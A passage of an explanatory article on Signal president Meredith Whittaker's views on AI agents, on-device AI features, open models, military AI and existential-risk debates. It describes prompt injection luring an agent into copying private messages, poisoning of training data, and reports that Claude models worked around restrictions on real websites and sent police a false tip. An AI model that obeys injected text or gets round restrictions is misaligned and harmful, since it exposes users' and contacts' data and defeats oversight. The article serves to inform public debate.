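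The European Commission proposed a broader law in May 2022. It would have let national authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to look for known and new images of child abuse and for attempts to groom children. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in November 2023. Two years later, the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from theirs, though the two sides still had to agree on a final text.

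A separate, temporary exemption from EU privacy rules had allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily. In April 2026 the Parliament voted to let it expire, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. Whittaker said again at the time that Signal would leave the EU rather than comply with a law that compromised its encryption. The vote mainly affected services that can read their users' messages, which Signal cannot do.

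### Why AI agents worry Whittaker

An AI agent can create the same problem as client-side scanning without any new law. It operates apps, accounts and devices to carry out tasks for a user, and may need to read the screen to do so. Signal has already decrypted the messages shown there so that the user can read them.

Whittaker has cited a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, could do all of a user's Christmas shopping after following family group chats to learn what everyone wanted. She said Copilot would need her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal messages, and the ability to write to her siblings in her name, The Next Web reported in June 2026. She said that, for Signal, this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor".

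The word is a stretch for someone who knowingly gives an agent access to their own messages, but it makes more sense for the other people in the chat. Her siblings might have chosen Signal to keep their conversation private, and nobody would have asked them whether an agent could read it.

She also thinks criminals and spies will target agents. *Signal's president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet's security* (Nolan, 2025) describes prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The agent mistakes the text for a command from its user and may send private data to the attacker. A malicious web page can't open someone's Signal messages on its own, but an agent with access to both could be tricked into copying the messages to the page.

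Whittaker's main complaint is about agents built into operating systems. Signal can design its own app carefully, but Apple, Google and Microsoft control the systems it runs on. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) called these companies' AI features an "existential threat" to Signal because they could leave it unable to guarantee the privacy it exists to provide. Once a feature captures a message, it may store the text in a database on the device or send it to a remote server, and Signal controls neither.

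### Blocking Recall, Siri and Gemini

Signal first acted against Recall, a Windows 11 feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and saves the text in a searchable database on the computer. Recall could keep a copy of a message that the sender had set to disappear. Microsoft had made Recall optional and encrypted the database after an outcry in 2024, but Signal still wanted to keep its messages out, so in May 2025 it started blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default.

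On 20 November 2026, Whittaker announced similar protection for phones against Apple's Siri AI and Android assistants such as Google's Gemini. When Pogorelec tested it for *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), a screenshot taken in the app came out as a white image with the Signal logo. Signal's methods differ because each operating system gives it different tools.

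| System | Signal's protection | Gaps | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Blocks screenshots, including those Recall takes | Software that gets messages some other way | No screenshots, and some screen readers and magnifiers may not work |
| iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots so that Siri AI can't read the screen | Message data stored as files on the phone | No screenshots |
| Android | Turns on "Screen security" when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen | Assistants that Signal can't detect, and stored files | No screenshots while the protection is on |
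| macOS 27 | None, but users can exclude Signal in the Siri settings | Screenshots, which Signal can't reliably block | Users have to change the setting themselves |

Users can turn off the blocks on Windows, iOS and Android to take a screenshot, but this also gives the AI features access to their contacts' messages, and the contacts can't prevent it. In a group chat, a single member with the protection off is enough to expose everyone's messages.

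Some agents don't come with the operating system. Whittaker gave the example of Meta's Muse, which asks for broad permissions during setup. She said many such agents use accessibility settings, which exist so that disabled people can operate apps. This makes the agents hard to block, because blocking their access may also block blind people's screen readers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the phone update. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) called it a useful new barrier and was pleased that it was on by default. That default is probably its greatest strength, since most people never look through their privacy settings.

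### The case for letting agents in

Agents read the screen to save people work. Cluley, in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, mentions adding an event to a calendar, which is tedious to do by hand when the date and address are in a chat. Whittaker told Nolan that "no one wants AI in their messaging app", but Nolan found consumer interest mixed, with some demand for translation and summaries. Meta promotes scam detection as a safety benefit and says its assistant can't read a message unless someone sends it to the assistant.

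Companies can also reduce the privacy risk by running the AI on the phone, so that a message never has to leave it. For jobs that need a bigger computer, they can use confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a server that the operator isn't supposed to be able to see. Signal uses similar technology to match address books. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Marlinspike now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. But people choose what to type into a chatbot, while an agent that reads the screen also takes in what other people have written.

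Whittaker answers that confidential computing still lets Apple or Google decide how much privacy people get. Running the AI on the phone keeps messages off company servers, but someone who gets into the phone may find a second copy of them, and prompt injection can still cause an agent with internet access to send them out. Signal has never been able to stop a recipient from photographing the screen or forwarding a message, but agents make the copying automatic and can do it on millions of phones at once. Whittaker therefore has good reason to object to access that is on by default. Her case is weaker when a person asks an agent to read one chat for one task.

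Whittaker wants operating system companies to give developers a simple way to keep AI out of an app's screen, files and notifications without breaking the app's other functions. She also wants proper documentation, because Signal's engineers spent months investigating Android and iOS to learn what the AI assistants did with app data. The opt-out would replace the clumsy ban on screenshots, but it would leave the decision to the developer. Users who wanted AI help with their own messages might be unable to allow it unless the developer offered a setting, as Signal does now. Whittaker said in November 2026 that Apple and Google were discussing the problem with Signal and that she was "cautiously optimistic".

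## Public views on AI risk and industry power, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT appeared less than three months after Whittaker became president of Signal, and AI was soon front-page news. Many of the warnings that followed were about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Whittaker thought the real problem was instead the small group of companies that controlled the technology.

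### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause work on their most advanced systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Sundar Pichai would not commit Google to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). In May more than 350 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

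According to the AI Now Institute, Whittaker mocked the May statement as technology leaders overpromising their product. In June she told the Guardian that these leaders were the people who could pause AI if they wanted to. That is a fair criticism of Altman and Amodei, who ran leading labs and kept building AI. It applies less well to the March letter, which neither of them signed, though Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

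Speaking to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, Whittaker warned that the technology industry had too much influence over efforts to regulate AI. She put her hopes in privacy law and labour organising, and said meaningful regulation would come from "the people who are most at risk of harm". Meyer (2023) heard her keynote in Berlin that week and, in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, counted her view among the extreme positions in the debate, along with the predictions of catastrophe.

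### The exchange with Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May 2023 to talk freely about AI's dangers. Whittaker responded within days in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, focusing much of her criticism on his record. She called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said she had not seen him at the employees' rallies or heard from him when Google hired a union-busting firm and forced out its critics. (Google says Whittaker chose to leave.) She argued that employees can only raise concerns if it is safe to do so, and that senior people who keep quiet while a company punishes its critics help make it unsafe. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2023).

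Hinton had also said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns about bias were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. Whittaker replied that the harms AI was already doing to Black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure jobs were existential for them. She interpreted Hinton's remark as a rich man's fear of losing his place among the most powerful. Her interpretation is a guess about his motives, and his argument could be right whatever they were.

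Hinton did not respond to Fast Company, but he answered the same criticism in August 2023, in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*. He said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had stayed silent about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still thought machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat than discrimination, but added that discrimination was happening now and needed urgent attention.

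Hinton's explanation covers only Gebru's case, so most of Whittaker's complaint about solidarity stands. The two have since moved closer on some points. In June 2024 Hinton endorsed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter in which current and former AI company employees asked for protection when raising concerns. Whittaker had asked Congress for similar protections in 2019. In terms close to Whittaker's, Hinton also told Fortune that for the owners of AI companies, "what's driving the research is short-term profits".

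### What "open" AI leaves closed

Some companies let anyone download their models, which supporters say spreads power over AI more widely. Whittaker examined that claim in two papers with Sarah Myers West and David Gray Widder, a researcher at Cornell Tech. *Open (For Business)* came out in August 2023, and Nature published *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* in November 2024.

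They found that "open" had no settled meaning. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run) but keeps the training data to itself and restricts use by its largest competitors. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has released models together with their data and code. At its best, Widder, Whittaker and West wrote, openness lets outsiders inspect a system, reuse it and build on it. But it does not give them the means to make a competing system:

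| What AI needs | What an open release can share | What large companies keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, sometimes code and documentation | The means to train the next model |
| Data | Sometimes the training set | Users' data, and money to license more |
| Labour | Little or nothing | Budgets for the people who label data and rate answers |
| Software | Free tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow | Influence over tools that began at Meta and Google |
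| Computing power | Nothing | Chips and data centres |

Openness can even help the large companies. When outside developers build on a company's free tools, the company can put their improvements into its own products. The three researchers also warned that companies use the word "open" to argue for exemptions from regulation.

Events soon tested the argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best public system. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones. By November 2026, American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were using Chinese open models because they were cheap and easy to adapt, according to a report by two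 US House committee chairs covered by The Record.

So openness has given AI buyers far more choice than the two papers would suggest. A business can also run an open model on its own machines without sending its customers' data to the developer, and that privacy should appeal to Whittaker as president of Signal.

The papers have proved more accurate about who can build the models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of AI chips, and Alibaba, another leading Chinese developer of open models, runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, far beyond any university or start-up. Whittaker repeated the argument in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, published in February 2026, and complained of a "rhetorical halo" around open-source AI. She added that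 open-source AI leaves the big companies' distribution networks and their power to set standards untouched.

### Military AI and the Chinese ship

In October 2024, Whittaker returned to military AI, the subject of her Project Maven protest, in *Mind the Gap*, a paper written with West and Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at AI Now. Governments worried mainly that someone might use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker thought this worry had drawn attention away from an existing danger, the use of AI to gather intelligence, conduct surveillance and choose targets.

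They gave two main reasons to keep commercial models out of that work. First, the models learn from huge collections of scraped data that include personal information, and nobody can reliably stop an adversary from using a model to identify or track people. Second, an attacker can plant false or malicious material in the public data that a commercial model learns from, and a military that adopts the model takes on that weakness. They argued that the limits governments were considering, on the computing power used in training or the release of weights, would solve neither problem, because smaller models already on the market can do the work. They concluded that armed forces may need to keep their AI systems separate from commercial models, and that personal data may need to stay out of those models altogether.

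This would be expensive, and a purpose-built military model might perform worse than a commercial one. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy instead aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

The same article describes the incident that became Whittaker's main example. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four unnamed sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already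 in the air. Just before the operation, officials checked the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), a newsletter summary of CNN's article, adds that the analyst used AI a second time to make the finding look like a standard intelligence report, and that the Pentagon did not comment. If the formatting detail is right, it helps explain why officers trusted the report, since they would have taken it for the work of trained analysts.

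CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and nobody has named the ship or the chatbot. The false report and the preparations to board are reasonably well supported for a secret operation, though the accounts are anonymous. One source said the report "almost started a war". CNN said more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked escalating into a conflict.

Whittaker used the stronger version in her BBC interview that October, saying the United States had almost gone to war with China, according to Mohan (2026), in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*. She dismissed fears of AI turning on humanity as fanciful stories told by alarmist boys, with no scientific basis. She said the risk was very real but came from careless use, and that a system that supplies false intelligence and nearly causes a war cannot count as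 superintelligent by any standard.

The ship incident is a good example of careless use. Someone relied on a chatbot for information that could have led to an armed clash, and several layers of the military nearly acted on it before anyone checked. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker had warned of this kind of failure about eighteen months earlier.

### The evidence for existential risk

The ship example is much weaker evidence about whether AI could escape human control. People who fear this mostly worry about future systems that are far more capable, and one unnamed chatbot's misreading of a cargo list does not show that AI is weak at everything else. Five weeks before the interview, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which had gone unsolved for generations. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live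 Science.

In 2023 Whittaker's argument was mainly about consciousness. She told Fast Company that there was no evidence that large models had any "spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers. In June 2026 she was still saying that chatbots are not sentient and "are not your friends", The Next Web reported. This is useful advice for people who confide in chatbots, but the case for existential risk does not depend on machines being conscious. It starts with a system that has a goal and the means to act on it. Such a system may look for a way around any restriction that blocks its goal, and if it is capable enough, people may be unable to stop it.

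Evidence for the middle part of that argument came in October 2026, when Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, during tests and internal use. In most of these cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

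Anthropic judged the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, so people could still pull the plug, as Whittaker had said. But they have to notice the problem first, and the Philadelphia police complained that the company took two months to detect and report the false tip. Whittaker's own view of the industry also gives a reason to doubt that unplugging would be easy, since companies that put profit first will be slow to switch off a product that earns them billions.

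None of this shows that extinction is likely. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the probability, and expert opinion is only a rough guide. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Whittaker can reasonably say that figures like this are guesses, but "no scientific basis" is too strong now that developers are documenting the behaviour the argument predicts.

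### Who gains from the warnings

Whittaker's second criticism is that talk of extinction helps the companies. A product that might end the world sounds very powerful, which helps sell it, and a company that warns of the danger gets a say in the rules. There is some support for this in TIME's June 2023 report that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

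But many of those giving the warnings had nothing to sell, and some shared Whittaker's fear of concentrated power. The pause letter said that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Companies have also fought rules based on these fears. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead official on AI, called the "Doomer narratives" wrong, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that human-level AI was close "a distraction and harmful". Both men had invested in technology companies, and they evidently didn't think such talk was good for the industry.

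In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Whittaker had said three years earlier that people in their position could pause AI if they wanted to. They can, but a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so its leaders can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone.

In November Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Gebru had made the same charge against AI companies in an October interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She wanted the companies to answer for harm under existing laws.

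Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic by delaying its own products. It could still favour the largest companies if smaller ones later had to meet the same requirements, since a rich company can more easily pay for testing and lawyers. Details of the law, such as whether it exempted small developers and who chose the testers, would matter more than its proposers' motives. Whittaker is right to be suspicious of rules that companies write for themselves, but companies' warnings can be true even when the companies gain from them.

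### Attention to present harms

Whittaker's third criticism is that speculation about future machines distracts people from present harms and from the question of who controls AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every case, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

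This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, and *Mind the Gap* makes a plausible case that a focus on future weapons narrowed the debate on military AI. Settling the matter would require evidence that work on discrimination, surveillance or labour lost money or political support because of concern about existential risk.

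Digital Watch's *Dilemmas around Ethics in AI* summarises a public discussion with Whittaker, which concluded that investment and lobbying had pushed AI safety off the agenda despite growing evidence of harm, including child suicides linked to chatbots. Whittaker argued that even the word "ethics" makes such harms an afterthought, when they result from how AI companies make money. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she had called the growth of AI in the hands of a few companies a "pretty profound threat" to online privacy, according to The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy* (2025).

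Some measures would help with both kinds of risk. Outside testers with proper access could look for both discrimination and models that evade restrictions, and an employee who discovers either needs the same legal protection. Other parts of Whittaker's programme have no equivalent in the safety proposals. Amodei's plan, for instance, would not reduce the data that companies collect or give their workers more power.
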